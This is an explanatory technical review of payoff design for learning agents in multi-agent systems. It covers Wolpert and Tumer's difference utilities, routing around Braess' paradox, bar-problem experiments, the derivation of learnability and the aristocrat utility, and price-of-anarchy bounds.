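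Wolpert and Tumer sometimes omit influences they know exist but expect to be small, because including them would add more noise than information. In the bar problem, they clamped only the agent's attendance in the current week and ignored how it might influence the other agents in later weeks. The agents still reached the best possible attendance pattern.

In the leader and follower problem, Wolpert and Tumer chose values for $G$ so that leaders who left their followers out of their effect sets would drive the group to the worst possible outcome. They then gave the leaders random guesses at their effect sets. Over 50 runs, performance started low and got worse, and it differed only slightly from performance when no leader's effect set included any followers.

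After 500 weeks, a separate program used past attendance to find, for each agent, the two others whose attendance was most strongly correlated with its own. It put those two into the agent's guessed effect set. Performance jumped almost at once and settled at the optimum. In another set of runs with randomly chosen values for $G$, the correction came at week 2,000 and caused a temporary dip, but the agents again reached the optimum.

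This is encouraging, but the problem was very easy for a method based on correlations. The followers copied their leader perfectly, and each leader had exactly two followers, which is the number the program looked for. In a real system, two agents might behave alike because both respond to the same weather or traffic jam, without either influencing the other. Adding such an agent to the effect set wouldn't make the payoff less factored, but if the size of the set is limited, it could take the place of an agent that belongs there.

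### Braess' paradox

Wolpert and Tumer's main test of the WLU outside toy problems was in network routing. Conventional routers use shortest-path routing, in which each router considers only the cost to its own packets. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) describes simulations of this problem that first appeared in a 1999 technical report. The designer wants a low total cost, so $G$ can be minus the total cost. For simplicity, the rest of this section states each agent's payoff as a cost to be minimized.

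Shortest-path routing can lead to Braess' paradox, in which adding a link to a network makes every journey slower. Wolpert and Tumer explain it with a road network they call Hex. Two roads connect town S to town D. Each has a narrow stretch, where the delay for each driver is $10x$ when $x$ drivers use it, and a long stretch, where the delay is $50 + x$. The narrow stretch comes first on one road and last on the other. When six drivers split evenly between the roads, each has a total delay of $30 + 53 = 83$.

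Adding a link between the roads, with a cost of $10 + x$ per driver, lets drivers take both narrow stretches and avoid both long ones. A driver alone on the network would have a cost of only 31 on this route, compared with 61 before. With six drivers, the first to try the link has a cost of $30 + 11 + 40 = 81$, which is 2 less than before. But this driver is now the fourth on the other road's narrow stretch, which raises the cost for each of the three drivers already there from 83 to 93. The cost for each of the two drivers left on the first road falls by 1. The total cost rises from 498 to 524.

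Since the link looks attractive, more drivers take it, until two drivers are on each of the three routes. All six now have a travel time of 92, which is 9 more than before the link existed, and nobody can do better by switching.

The WLU would stop the first driver from using the link. Without this driver, the other five would have a total cost of 393. The driver's cost under the WLU is therefore $498 - 393 = 105$ if it stays on the old road and $524 - 393 = 131$ if it takes the link. Staying is the right decision because, with six drivers, the total cost is lowest if nobody uses the link. Tolls could have a similar effect, but they add a charge to the cost of the link, while the WLU replaces the driver's cost altogether.

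### The payoff for each router

In the simulations, each agent decides where one router sends the traffic for one destination. Traffic enters the network in waves, and each wave reaches its destination before the next one starts. The cost of passing through a router depends on its average load over a recent period, since real congestion takes time to build up and clear.

A routing decision has an enormous effect set. It changes the load on routers further along, which changes what other routers observe and learn, and it leaves behind congestion for later waves. Wolpert and Tumer ignored almost all of this. Their estimate of the effect set was simply all the traffic in the same wave with the same destination. The agent's payoff is therefore the cost of the whole wave, minus what the wave would have cost if all the traffic for that destination had vanished:

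$$g_d = \sum_{t}\sum_{r}\Big[\,x_r V_r(X_r) - x_r^{-d}\, V_r\big(X_r^{-d}\big)\Big].$$

The sums run over the time steps $t$ of the wave and over all routers $r$. For each router, $x_r$ is the load at that step, $X_r$ is the average recent load, and $V_r$ gives the cost per packet. The superscript $-d$ marks loads that exclude traffic for destination $d$.

Every agent that handles traffic for $d$ has this same payoff, so the agents for one destination act as a team. Wolpert and colleagues call such a group a "subworld" and show that the payoffs are factored for each group as a whole if no group's behaviour affects what the other groups do later. In their own experiments, they paid little attention to whether this condition held. Wolpert and Tumer add that a shared payoff can make a rough guess about effect sets partly come true. If two agents receive the same payoff, each one's reward depends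 on what the other does, so each learns to respond to the other and they end up in each other's effect sets.

The payoff is reasonably practical to compute. Each router can work out its own term from the traffic it sees. In the experiments by Wolpert and colleagues, every packet carried a running total of these terms, and the destination sent the totals back to the routers that had forwarded the packets.

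Leaving out later waves let Wolpert and Tumer give each agent its feedback at the end of the wave, without waiting for the congestion to clear. But ignoring later traffic can raise the average cost even when there is only one router, as *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* (Tumer and Wolpert, 1999) shows with a small example. A router sends one packet at a time down link A or link B. If it sent a fraction $p$ of its last 1,000 packets down A, the next packet's cost is $p^2$ on A and $1 - p$ on B. A router that always picks the lower-cost link ends up with $p$ near 0.618, where the two costs are equal, and its average cost per packet is at least 0.380. If it kept $p$ near 0.548, the average would be at most 0.371. Picking the lower-cost link is better for the present packet but raises that link's cost for later ones.

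### Results of the routing experiments

Wolpert and Tumer simulated four kinds of network, with 5 to 18 routers, before and after adding links, and averaged each result over 20 runs. The shortest-path routers were idealised in that they always had access to the recent load on every router. The agents with the WLU used a very simple learning method. For each possible decision, an agent looked up the most similar situation in its memory and predicted the same payoff. Its first memories came from a period of shortest-path routing.

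These are the average costs per packet on the Hex network. The last column shows the lowest cost possible under the cost formulas with the link in place, if traffic can divide among the three routes in any steady proportions.

| Load | Shortest path, before link | Shortest path, after link | WLU, before link | WLU, after link | Lowest possible, after link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 | 31.00 |
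| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 | 64.33 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 | 71.85 |

In light traffic the link helps everyone, and both designs use it well. At a load of 3, it raises the cost of shortest-path routing by about 10% but lowers the cost under the WLU. At a load of 4, it raises the cost of shortest-path routing by 21%. The cost under the WLU also rises slightly, from 72.25 to 73.41, so the WLU design doesn't avoid the paradox completely. But there was little to gain at this load, since even perfect use of the link would have lowered the cost only to 71.85.

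The other networks show a similar pattern. This table counts the combinations of traffic level and cost formula in which adding links made things worse:

| Network | Cases | Worse with shortest path | Worse with WLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootes | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Hex | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Butterfly | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Ray | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 26 | 18 | 5 |

Wolpert and Tumer write that adding the link to the Bootes network hurt shortest-path routing six times and the WLU design once, but their own figures show seven and two. The damage was usually much smaller under the WLU, where cost rose by at most about 7% (from 41.07 to 44.13), compared with up to 31% under shortest-path routing. With the added links in place, the WLU design had a lower cost than shortest-path routing in 20 of the 26 cases, tied in four and had a slightly higher cost in two, both in light traffic. Wolpert and Tumer say that shortest-path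 costs were up to 32% higher, but the largest gap in their results is 41%, on the Bootes network in its lightest traffic (8.35 against 5.93).

### How strong is the evidence?

The WLU agents had help in all of the results above, so the comparison with the shortest-path routers was less even than it looks. Wolpert and Tumer stress that the agents won with less information than those routers, but a "steering" setting of 0.5 handed part of the routing decisions to a second version of the design, which knew the load on every router and calculated the payoff of each option exactly. They describe this version as a stand-in for a better learning method, which is reasonable, but a router in a real network would not have that help.

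The experiments also varied the amount of help. On the Bootes and Butterfly networks, the agents needed very little. On the Hex network, agents without any help did about as well as shortest-path routing. On the Ray network, where many more routers have a choice to make, agents without help did worse than shortest-path routing, but a small amount of help put them ahead. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the WLU gives routers the right goal, but much weaker evidence that simple learners can reach this goal from local information.

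The 1999 experiments by Wolpert and colleagues allow a fairer comparison of the goals, because they include a version of each design with full knowledge of the loads. On two networks, each tested at three levels of traffic, the WLU routers always had shorter delays than the shortest-path routers. In the heaviest traffic, for example, the average delay was 6.35 against 6.94. Both kinds of router had the same information, so the difference must come from the payoffs. The learning agents averaged 6.82, but they too had help, since they chose at random between their own preferred path and the one a fully informed shortest-path router would take.

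Neither set of experiments shows whether the subtraction in the WLU is useful for routing. On the Hex network all the traffic has the same destination, so removing it leaves no traffic and the subtracted cost is zero. Each agent's payoff is then the cost of the entire wave, which is the team payoff. So the Hex results show the benefit of giving routers a factored payoff, but any other factored payoff might have done as well. The Butterfly and Ray networks have two destinations, so there the subtracted term affects the payoffs. But Wolpert and Tumer report no runs with the team payoff on any of their networks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to the subtraction.

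## Learnability and the aristocrat utility

All difference utilities for a given $G$ share the same equilibria, but some are easier to learn from than others. Many agents can only find an equilibrium by trying actions and observing their payoffs, and in a large group the team payoff also depends on everyone else's actions. Experiments on the bar problem can show how much the subtraction in the WLU helps with this, which the routing experiments couldn't.

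### How the noise grows

Suppose $G$ is the sum of the contributions of $N$ agents, $G = X_1 + \dots + X_N$, where $X_j$ depends only on agent $j$'s action. Agent $i$ is comparing two actions whose contributions differ by $\delta$. The other agents are still experimenting, so their contributions vary independently from round to round, each with variance $\sigma^2$.

Under the team payoff, agent $i$ receives its own contribution plus the sum of the other $N-1$ agents' contributions. The variances of independent quantities add, so the noise has variance $(N-1)\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{N-1}$. The signal $\delta$ does not depend on $N$.

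The agent can average out the noise by trying each action $m$ times and comparing the two average payoffs. The difference between these averages has mean $\delta$ and variance $2(N-1)\sigma^2/m$. If the agent wants $\delta$ to be $k$ times the standard deviation of this difference, it needs

$$m = \frac{2k^2 (N-1)\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

trials of each action. With $\delta = \sigma$ and $k = 2$, that is 80 trials for a group of 11 agents, 800 for 101 agents and 8,000 for 1,001 agents. The WLU with clamping to "absent" leaves only $X_i$, so one trial of each action is enough.

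The formula makes the team payoff look easier to learn from than it is, because it treats the other agents' behavior as fixed. If they are learning too, the agent's early trials may be out of date before it has collected enough.

*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) measured this growth in a game where $N$ agents each place one unit of demand on one of $N$ resources and share a penalty for congestion. The variance of each agent's learning signal rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, roughly in proportion to the number of agents. In the example above, an agent's marginal contribution contains no noise from other agents, so Yang and Liu's claim that the noise still grows with $N$ when agents learn from their marginal contributions isn't true in general.

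### Measuring learnability

Learnability compares how strongly a payoff responds to the agent's own action with how much it varies because of everyone else. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, define it for a pair of actions $a$ and $b$. In a slightly simplified form, their definition is

$$\Lambda_i(a,b) = \frac{\big|\,E[g_i \mid a] - E[g_i \mid b]\,\big|}{\sqrt{\sum_{a'} f(a')\,\mathrm{Var}(g_i \mid a')}}.$$

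The averages and variances are over the other agents' possible actions, and $f$ assigns the agent's own actions weights that sum to 1. In the example above, the team payoff has a learnability of $\delta/(\sigma\sqrt{N-1})$, so the number of trials needed is $2k^2/\Lambda_i^2$. Halving the learnability quadruples that number. The WLU's learnability is infinite in this example because the denominator is zero.

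An older, linearised version is easier to calculate when actions are numbers that can change smoothly:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lVert \partial g_i/\partial z_i \rVert}{\lVert \partial g_i/\partial z_{-i} \rVert}.$$

The numerator is the rate at which the payoff changes with the agent's own action, and the denominator is the rate at which it changes with the actions of the others. If $G$ is the sum of the agents' actions, the team payoff has $\lambda_i = 1/\sqrt{N-1}$. As *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* points out, the WLU and the team payoff have the same numerator, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action. The WLU's advantage is its smaller denominator. Removing one agent from a large group hardly changes how $G$ responds to the others, so most of that response cancels in the subtraction.

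Multiplying a payoff by 100 doesn't change its learnability, but it may change what the agent does, since many learning rules depend on the absolute size of the payoff. Wolpert therefore claims only that a more learnable payoff leads to better choices once it has been suitably rescaled. The argument also assumes that the learner tends to choose better when the payoffs of its actions become easier to tell apart. This assumption isn't a theorem, though it holds for any sensible learning rule.

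Wolpert uses the agents' "intelligence" scores, which rank each action against the agent's alternatives, to show how learnability affects $G$. The value of $G$ that a system reaches depends on three factors. The first is how well the agents score by their own payoffs, which learnability affects. The second is how closely those scores match their scores by $G$, and factoredness makes the two identical. The third is how high $G$ is when every agent scores well by $G$, which depends on whether the agents are stuck near a poor local maximum, the traditional concern of search algorithms. This decomposition follows from the rules of probability alone, so it holds for any agents and any payoffs.

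### Why some noise has to stay

The ideal payoff would be factored and depend only on the agent's own action. Such a payoff exists when the agents' contributions simply add up, but usually not otherwise. In the two-site example, agent 2 should go to B if agent 1 is at A, and to A if agent 1 is at B. A factored payoff therefore has to rank the two sites differently in these two cases, which a payoff that depends only on agent 2's own action cannot do.

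Wolpert generalizes this argument. Whenever an agent's best action depends on what the others do, a factored payoff must vary with the others' actions too. Some of that variation will look like noise to an agent that can't see the others' actions before it chooses. The designer can therefore only look for the factored payoff with the least noise, or give up some factoredness to reduce the noise. Wolpert and Lawson did the latter when an unfactored payoff worked better for agents with a partial view of the system.

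### Deriving the aristocrat utility

We want the most learnable difference utility, $g_i = G(z_i, z_{-i}) - D_i(z_{-i})$. We now treat the others' actions as random and assume they don't depend on agent $i$'s current action. Then $D_i$ has the same average whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels from the numerator of the learnability. We only have to make the denominator as small as possible.

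1. Average $G$ over the agent's own actions, using the weights $f$, while holding the others' actions fixed. Call the result $\bar G_i(z_{-i}) = \sum_a f(a)\,G(a, z_{-i})$.
2. Split the payoff from action $a$ into two parts, $[G(a, z_{-i}) - \bar G_i(z_{-i})]$ and $[\bar G_i(z_{-i}) - D_i(z_{-i})]$.
3. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance. When we average over $a$ with weights $f$, the covariances cancel, because the deviations from $\bar G_i$ average to zero.
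4. This leaves

$$\sum_a f(a)\,\mathrm{Var}(g_i \mid a) = \sum_a f(a)\,\mathrm{Var}\big(G(a, z_{-i}) - \bar G_i(z_{-i})\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(\bar G_i(z_{-i}) - D_i(z_{-i})\big).$$

The designer can't change the first sum on the right, because it doesn't contain $D_i$. The last term is zero if $D_i$ equals $\bar G_i$, give or take a constant. So the most learnable difference utility is

$$\text{AU}_i(z) = G(z) - \sum_a f(a)\,G(a, z_{-i}).$$

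The aristocrat utility (AU) measures how much better the agent's action was than its average action. Its formula is best for every pair of actions.

We can check this on agent 2 in the two-site example. Suppose agent 1 is equally likely to be at either site, and give agent 2's two actions equal weight:

| Payoff | Average at A | Average at B | Average variance | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
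| Team payoff | 12 | 9 | 14.5 | 0.79 |
| WLU, clamp to absent | 5 | 2 | 14.5 | 0.79 |
| WLU, clamp to A | 0 | −3 | 24.5 | 0.61 |
| AU | 1.5 | −1.5 | 12.25 | 0.86 |

Going to A is better by 3 on average under every payoff, but the variances differ. The AU is slightly more learnable than the other payoffs. Removing the agent is no better than using the team payoff here, and clamping the agent to A is worse.

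These differences are small because there is only one other agent. If $G$ also included the output of a distant group, varying independently with variance 1,000, the learnability of the team payoff would fall to 0.09, while the other three would not change. Wolpert proves more generally that the WLU is far more learnable than the team payoff if most of the variation in $G$ comes from things the agent can't affect.

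The derivation compares only difference utilities, and Wolpert notes that a payoff built from a curved, increasing function of $G$ might be even more learnable. His argument linking learnability to good choices also relies on the approximation that switching payoffs only shifts and stretches the spread of values for each action. He warns that agents may do worse with the AU than with the team payoff where this approximation fails badly.

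### Clamping to the average action

The WLU with an average-action clamp is a cheap approximation to the AU, because it averages the agent's actions first and then needs only one extra evaluation of $G$:

$$G(z) - G\Big(\sum_a f(a)\,a,\; z_{-i}\Big).$$

The two payoffs are equal if $G$ changes linearly with the agent's own action for any fixed actions by the others. They are also equal if $f$ puts all its weight on a single action, because then both clamp to that action. Every WLU that clamps to a possible action is therefore an AU with all its weight on that action.

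In the bar problem the two are close but not equal. Suppose a night with $y$ visitors is worth $ye^{-y/3}$, three other agents attend, and our agent comes one week in seven. The average value of the night is then 1.097, while putting the average attendance of $3\tfrac{1}{7}$ into the formula gives 1.102. Since the error depends only on how many others attend, it adds a little noise but leaves the payoff factored.

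The weights should match how often the agent currently takes each action, which changes whenever its payoff does. Out-of-date weights leave the payoff factored but can make it less learnable. Wolpert and Tumer avoided the problem in their experiments by giving all actions equal weight and using the same average action for every agent. They expected this guess to be more accurate early on, before the agents had specialised.

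### One night at the bar

Wolpert and Tumer tested these ideas on a version of the bar problem with 60 agents and seven nights. A night with $y$ visitors is worth $\phi(y) = y e^{-y/c}$, which is highest when $y = c$, and $G$ is the sum of these values over the week. In the simplest version each agent attends one night and $c = 3$.

Two visitors make a night worth 1.027, three make it worth 1.104 and four make it worth 1.054. The third visitor therefore adds about 0.077, and the fourth subtracts about 0.049. Spreading 60 agents evenly over the week gives a total of about 3.5. The best arrangement has three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the remaining night, for a total of 6.62.

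That arrangement is an equilibrium. An agent on a quiet night has a marginal contribution of 0.077 and would do worse on any other night. An agent on the packed night contributes almost exactly zero, but if it moved to a quiet night, it would be the fourth visitor there and contribute −0.049.

The agents can also reach an arrangement like this. With nine visitors on a night, the ninth subtracts 0.108, while with 20 visitors the twentieth subtracts only 0.008, because the night has little value left to lose. Agents on moderately crowded nights therefore gain by moving to the most crowded one, which reduces attendance on the others.

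We can now compare the payoffs. Let $y_k$ be the number of other agents on night $k$, and let $M_k = \phi(y_k + 1) - \phi(y_k)$ be what one more visitor would add. If the agent attends night $d$, its payoff is:

| Design | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Team payoff | $M_d + \sum_k \phi(y_k)$ |
| WLU, clamp to no nights | $M_d$ |
| WLU, clamp to all seven nights | $M_d - \sum_k M_k$ |
| AU with equal weights | $M_d - \tfrac{1}{7}\sum_k M_k$ |

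The average-action clamp gives approximately the payoff in the last row. All four payoffs contain the signal $M_d$ and differ only in their other terms. Clamping to all nights subtracts seven times as much as the AU. If the $M_k$ varied independently, each with variance $v$, the noise would have variance $v$ for the clamp to no nights, $6v/7$ for the AU and $6v$ for the clamp to all nights. So we should expect the clamp to no nights to do nearly as well as the average-action clamp, and the clamp to all nights to do much worse.

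### Results of the bar experiments

Wolpert and Tumer ran six versions of the problem, in which agents attended between one and six nights a week. They raised $c$ from 3 to 15 as the number of nights increased, to keep the crowding roughly constant. In each version an agent chose among seven attendance patterns. It kept an estimate of the payoff from each pattern, giving more weight to recent weeks, and usually chose patterns with high estimates. Each result is an average over 20 runs.

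- **Average clamp:** Agents did well in all six versions.
- **Clamp to no nights:** Performance fell slightly as the agents attended more nights.
- **Clamp to all nights:** Agents did poorly when they attended only a few nights, but matched the average clamp when they attended six.
- **Team payoff:** Agents did poorly in every version, and their performance fell much more steeply as they attended more nights.

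This is close to what the theory predicts. An agent that attends six nights out of seven has an average attendance of $6/7$ on each night, which is close to attending every night, while an agent that attends one night has an average of $1/7$, which is close to attending none. Each fixed clamp did well where it was near the average and worse where it was far from it.

The payoffs also differed in how sensitive they were to the amount of exploration. This is controlled by a "temperature" $T$, where the probability of each choice is proportional to $e^{\text{estimate}/T}$. Wolpert and Tumer varied the temperature in the one-night version. The average clamp worked well over a wide range of temperatures, until the agents were choosing almost at random. The clamp to no nights worked well over a narrower range. The clamp to all nights and the team payoff both did worse and were more sensitive to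 the temperature.

The best temperatures were between 0.01 and 0.02 for the three clamps and between 0.1 and 0.2 for the team payoff. The difference in payoff between being the third visitor on one night and the fourth on another is about 0.126. An agent that had learned this difference exactly would choose the better night more than 500 times as often as the worse one at a temperature of 0.02, but less than twice as often at 0.2. The team payoff probably needed high temperatures because agents' estimates of it were so noisy that, with less exploration, they would have settled on whichever night happened to coincide with a good week.

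### How much do these experiments show?

In the earlier simulations by Wolpert and colleagues, with 168 agents, those with the WLU reached the optimum more than 30 times faster than those with the team payoff when all nights counted equally, and five times faster when only one night counted. After 2,000 weeks in a typical run with equal nights, the weekly total was 13.05 with the WLU, 6.01 with the team payoff, and 3.25 with equal sharing. The team payoff worked well in small groups but got worse as the group grew, while group size hardly affected the WLU.

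The factor of 30 may exaggerate the benefit of the WLU. Wolpert and colleagues used the same learning settings, including the temperature, for every payoff, and the later experiment found that the team payoff does best at a temperature about ten times higher. Learnability also didn't predict the speed-up accurately. Wolpert and colleagues estimated that the WLU was about 11 times as learnable as the team payoff, which would mean about 120 times fewer trials under the formula for independent contributions.

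The 60-agent experiment is fairer because Wolpert and Tumer chose the best temperature for each payoff separately. It is good evidence that the subtraction helps simple learners and that the choice of clamp matters. But the bar problem suits the method unusually well. The designer knows the exact formula for $G$, which is the same every night, and agents affect one another only through attendance. The best attendance pattern is also easy to work out by hand. The experiment therefore shows which payoff is easiest to learn from, but not whether a group of learning agents is a good way to solve such a problem.

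### Choosing imperfect devices

Tumer and Wolpert later tried the AU on a problem that is hard to solve directly. The task is to choose, from a batch of measuring devices that each have a fixed error, a subset whose average error is as close to zero as possible. Each device has its own agent, which decides whether to include it. Tumer and Wolpert averaged each result over 1,000 runs of 200 steps, with 50 runs on each of 20 batches.

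With 100 devices, agents with the AU did best. A greedy search, which generated a new subset at each step and kept it if it beat the best so far, came second. Agents with the team payoff had difficulty learning. The gap between the AU and greedy search widened as the batch grew, reaching a factor of twenty with 1,000 devices. Errors have more ways to cancel in a larger batch, so even choosing devices at random gives better results as the batch grows. Only the AU agents, not the WLU agents, improved faster than random choice did.

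Greedy search is a weak baseline, though. It measured only the quality of one subset per step, whereas the AU also gave every agent the change in the result if its device had switched. A search that used this information to switch the most helpful device would have been a stronger baseline. The AU's advantage over the WLU also seems larger than learnability can explain. With two equally weighted actions, the AU's noise has half the variance of the WLU's, so the AU is only about 1.4 times as learnable. The scale of the payoffs or some detail of the learning rule may also have contributed.

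### An independent test

All of these simulations come from the people who invented the payoffs. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) tested the same idea independently in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, using small language models as agents. Each agent answered a school maths problem, a router picked one answer, and the group earned a reward only for that answer. They compared the team payoff with a payoff based on removing one agent from the pool, and registered their plan for the training runs in advance. With nine agents, the removal payoff led to faster learning and still worked at twice the learning rate. With three agents, they found no difference. This fits the calculation for independent contributions, in which a small group has little noise to remove.

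Ben-Gal and Tong also extend the theory to cases where nobody can calculate the subtracted term exactly. They divide the noise in an agent's learning signal into noise that no subtraction can remove, noise from subtracting a term other than the best one, and noise from errors in estimating the subtracted term. The first two correspond to the two terms in the derivation of the AU, although for their type of learner the best average to subtract weights the actions differently. The bar experiments had no estimation errors because the agents had an exact formula for $G$. If such errors added more noise than the subtraction removed, the agents would learn faster from the team payoff.

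## How good the equilibria are

Payoffs that are easy to learn from help agents reach an equilibrium, but the equilibrium may be a poor one. With factored payoffs, the equilibria are the local maxima of $G$, which can be far below the best possible value. Game theorists measure the shortfall with two ratios. If $E$ is the set of equilibria and $G$ is never negative,

$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\min_{z \in E} G(z)}{\max_z G(z)}, \qquad \text{price of stability} = \frac{\max_{z \in E} G(z)}{\max_z G(z)}.$$

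The price of anarchy describes the worst equilibrium and the price of stability the best one. Both lie between 0 and 1 and, despite the word "price", higher is better. Some authors use the reciprocals, writing 2 where we write 1/2. Designers often have to choose payoffs before they know the exact agents and sites. In that case, each ratio means its lowest value over all the problems that could arise.

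Difference utilities, including marginal-contribution payoffs and the team payoff, always have a price of stability of 1, because every global maximum of $G$ is an equilibrium when payoffs are factored. They also all have the same price of anarchy, because they have the same equilibria.

### A poor equilibrium

Suppose agent 1 can cover site P, worth 10, or site Q, worth 9. Agent 2 can cover P or site R, worth 1. As before, a second agent at the same site adds nothing. With the WLU and clamping to "absent", the payoffs are:

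| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | WLU of agent 1 | WLU of agent 2 | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| P | R | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Q | P | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Q | R | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The best arrangement has agent 1 at Q and agent 2 at P, for a total of 19. But there is also an equilibrium with agent 1 at P and agent 2 at R, for a total of 11. Agent 1's payoff would drop from 10 to 9 by moving to Q, and agent 2's would drop from 1 to 0 by moving to P. The price of stability is 1, and the price of anarchy is 11/19, or about 0.58.

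Agent 1 would have to give up 1 so that agent 2 could add 9 more. Agent 1's WLU doesn't include agent 2's gain, because it holds agent 2's action fixed.

The example gets slightly worse if Q is worth 10 and R is worth nothing. Neither agent then gains by leaving P and R, so the pair can be stuck at 10 when 20 is possible. For objectives like this one, an equilibrium always achieves at least half the best possible total.

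### Diminishing returns

Let $V(S)$ be the value of any collection $S$ of agents' choices, with $V(\emptyset) = 0$, so that $G(z) = V(\{z_1, \dots, z_n\})$. The objective is monotone if adding a choice never lowers $V$. It is submodular if a choice $s$ never adds more to a larger collection than to a smaller one:

$$V(A \cup \{s\}) - V(A) \;\ge\; V(B \cup \{s\}) - V(B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B.$$

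This is the mathematical form of diminishing returns. Covering sites is a simple example, since choosing a site adds its full value if nobody is there yet and nothing otherwise.

Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, proved that if $G$ is monotone and submodular, every equilibrium under a broad class of payoffs is worth at least half the optimum. Marden and Wierman later applied this result to payoff design. To prove it for the WLU, let $a$ be any equilibrium and $o$ the best joint action. Suppose every agent takes both its equilibrium action and its optimal action. This may be impossible in practice, but the proof only needs $V$ to be defined on the combined collection $a \cup o$.

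1. Adding choices never lowers $V$, so $V(o) \le V(a \cup o)$.
2. Start from $a$ and add the optimal actions one at a time. Each action $o_i$ adds at most what it would have added to $a_{-i}$, because $a_{-i}$ is a smaller collection. So
$$V(a \cup o) \le V(a) + \sum_i \big[V(a_{-i} \cup \{o_i\}) - V(a_{-i})\big].$$
3. Each bracket is the WLU that agent $i$ would receive if it alone switched to $o_i$. At an equilibrium, this can't exceed the WLU it already has, so the right-hand side is at most $V(a) + \sum_i \text{WLU}_i(a)$.
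4. Now build up the equilibrium one agent at a time. The amounts that agents add on arrival sum to $V(a)$. An agent's WLU is what it adds when all the others are already there, which is at most what it added on arrival. So $\sum_i \text{WLU}_i(a) \le V(a)$.

Together these steps give $G(o) \le 2\,G(a)$. In the original P, Q, R example, the chain of inequalities reads

$$19 \;\le\; 20 = 11 + 9 + 0 \;\le\; 11 + 10 + 1 = 22 = 2 \times 11.$$

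In the version where Q is worth 10 and R is worth nothing, every inequality becomes an equality, so the bound is tight.

### What the bound covers

The proof requires of the payoffs only that each agent receives at least its marginal contribution and that the payoffs add up to at most $G$. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2016) restate Vetta's theorems in this form in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups*, calling a system "valid" if its payoffs meet both conditions. Equal sharing of each site's value meets them when returns diminish and depend only on how many agents are at the site. The team payoff fails the second condition because the agents' payoffs add up to $nG$, but the bound still holds for it because it has the same equilibria as the WLU.

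The bound also applies to agents that never converge to an equilibrium. The proof compares each agent's payoff only with what the agent would get by playing its part in the best joint action. If each agent does at least as well over time as it would have by always playing that part, the average value of $G$ is at least half the optimum. This matters because Tumer and Wolpert doubted that large adaptive systems spend much time near equilibrium.

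*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) shows that making agents care more about the group doesn't improve the worst-case equilibrium. In its example, which resembles P, Q and R, two agents can be stuck at half the optimum however much weight each gives to the total.

If $G$ is submodular but not monotone, Vetta's theorem has an extra term:

$$G(a) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \Big( G(o) + \sum_i \big[\text{what } a_i \text{ adds to } a_{-i} \cup o\big] \Big).$$

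The bracketed amounts can be negative when an extra agent does harm, and the guarantee may then be worthless. The bar problem isn't even submodular, since the ninth visitor on a night can reduce the global objective by more than the twentieth does. So this theorem doesn't explain the good results of the bar experiments.

Vetta's conditions are still used outside payoff design. For example, *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) applies them to competing generative AI models and again finds a worst case of one half. The conditions leave out costs that the agents bear themselves. *Compensation Design* (2026) adds these private costs and a limited budget, and finds that a game may then have no pure equilibrium under the Shapley value, a standard sharing rule that averages an agent's marginal contribution over all orders of arrival.

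### Without diminishing returns

Suppose two agents can each work alone and produce 1, or work on a joint project that produces 10 if both take part and nothing otherwise.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | WLU of agent 1 | WLU of agent 2 | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Alone | Joint | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Joint | Alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint | Joint | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If both agents work alone, either one's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if it switched to the joint project. Working alone is therefore an equilibrium, although it produces a fifth of what is possible. If the project were worth 10,000, the price of anarchy would be 0.0002. The objective isn't submodular, because joining the project adds nothing if the other agent hasn't joined and 10 if it has.

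The half-of-optimum proof fails at step 2. From the poor equilibrium, the second agent to join the project adds 10 but would have added nothing by switching alone. Step 4 also fails, because the payoffs for the joint project add up to 20.

Agents who can agree to move together would escape this trap. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) considers equilibria that no group of agents would want to leave. In a game where agents share the value they produce, if every agent receives at least a fraction $\gamma$ of its marginal contribution, such an equilibrium achieves at least $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ of the optimal value, even without diminishing returns. If the pair split the 10 equally, each gets half of its marginal contribution, so $\gamma = 1/2$ and the guarantee is one third of the optimum. But such an equilibrium may not exist, and many artificial agents have no way to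 make agreements.

### Paying for crowding

Difference utilities guarantee a price of stability of 1, but a designer may care more about the worst equilibrium. Suppose $j$ agents at a site worth $v$ produce a total value of $v\,w(j)$. The designer pays each of them $v f(j)$, having chosen the numbers $f(1), f(2), \dots$ in advance. For coverage, where $w(j) = 1$ for every $j \ge 1$, the WLU sets $f(1) = 1$ and every other $f(j)$ to zero, while equal sharing sets $f(j) = 1/j$.

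In the example with P, Q and R, let $f(1) = 1$ and $f(2) = 0.418$. If agent 1 is at P and agent 2 is at R, agent 2 can raise its payoff from 1 to 4.18 by moving to P. This lowers $G$ from 11 to 10, so the payoffs aren't factored. But agent 1 now receives only 4.18 at P and would receive 9 at Q, so it moves, and $G$ rises to 19. The poor equilibrium has disappeared because agent 2 gains from a move that temporarily lowers $G$.

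### Finding the worst case with a linear program

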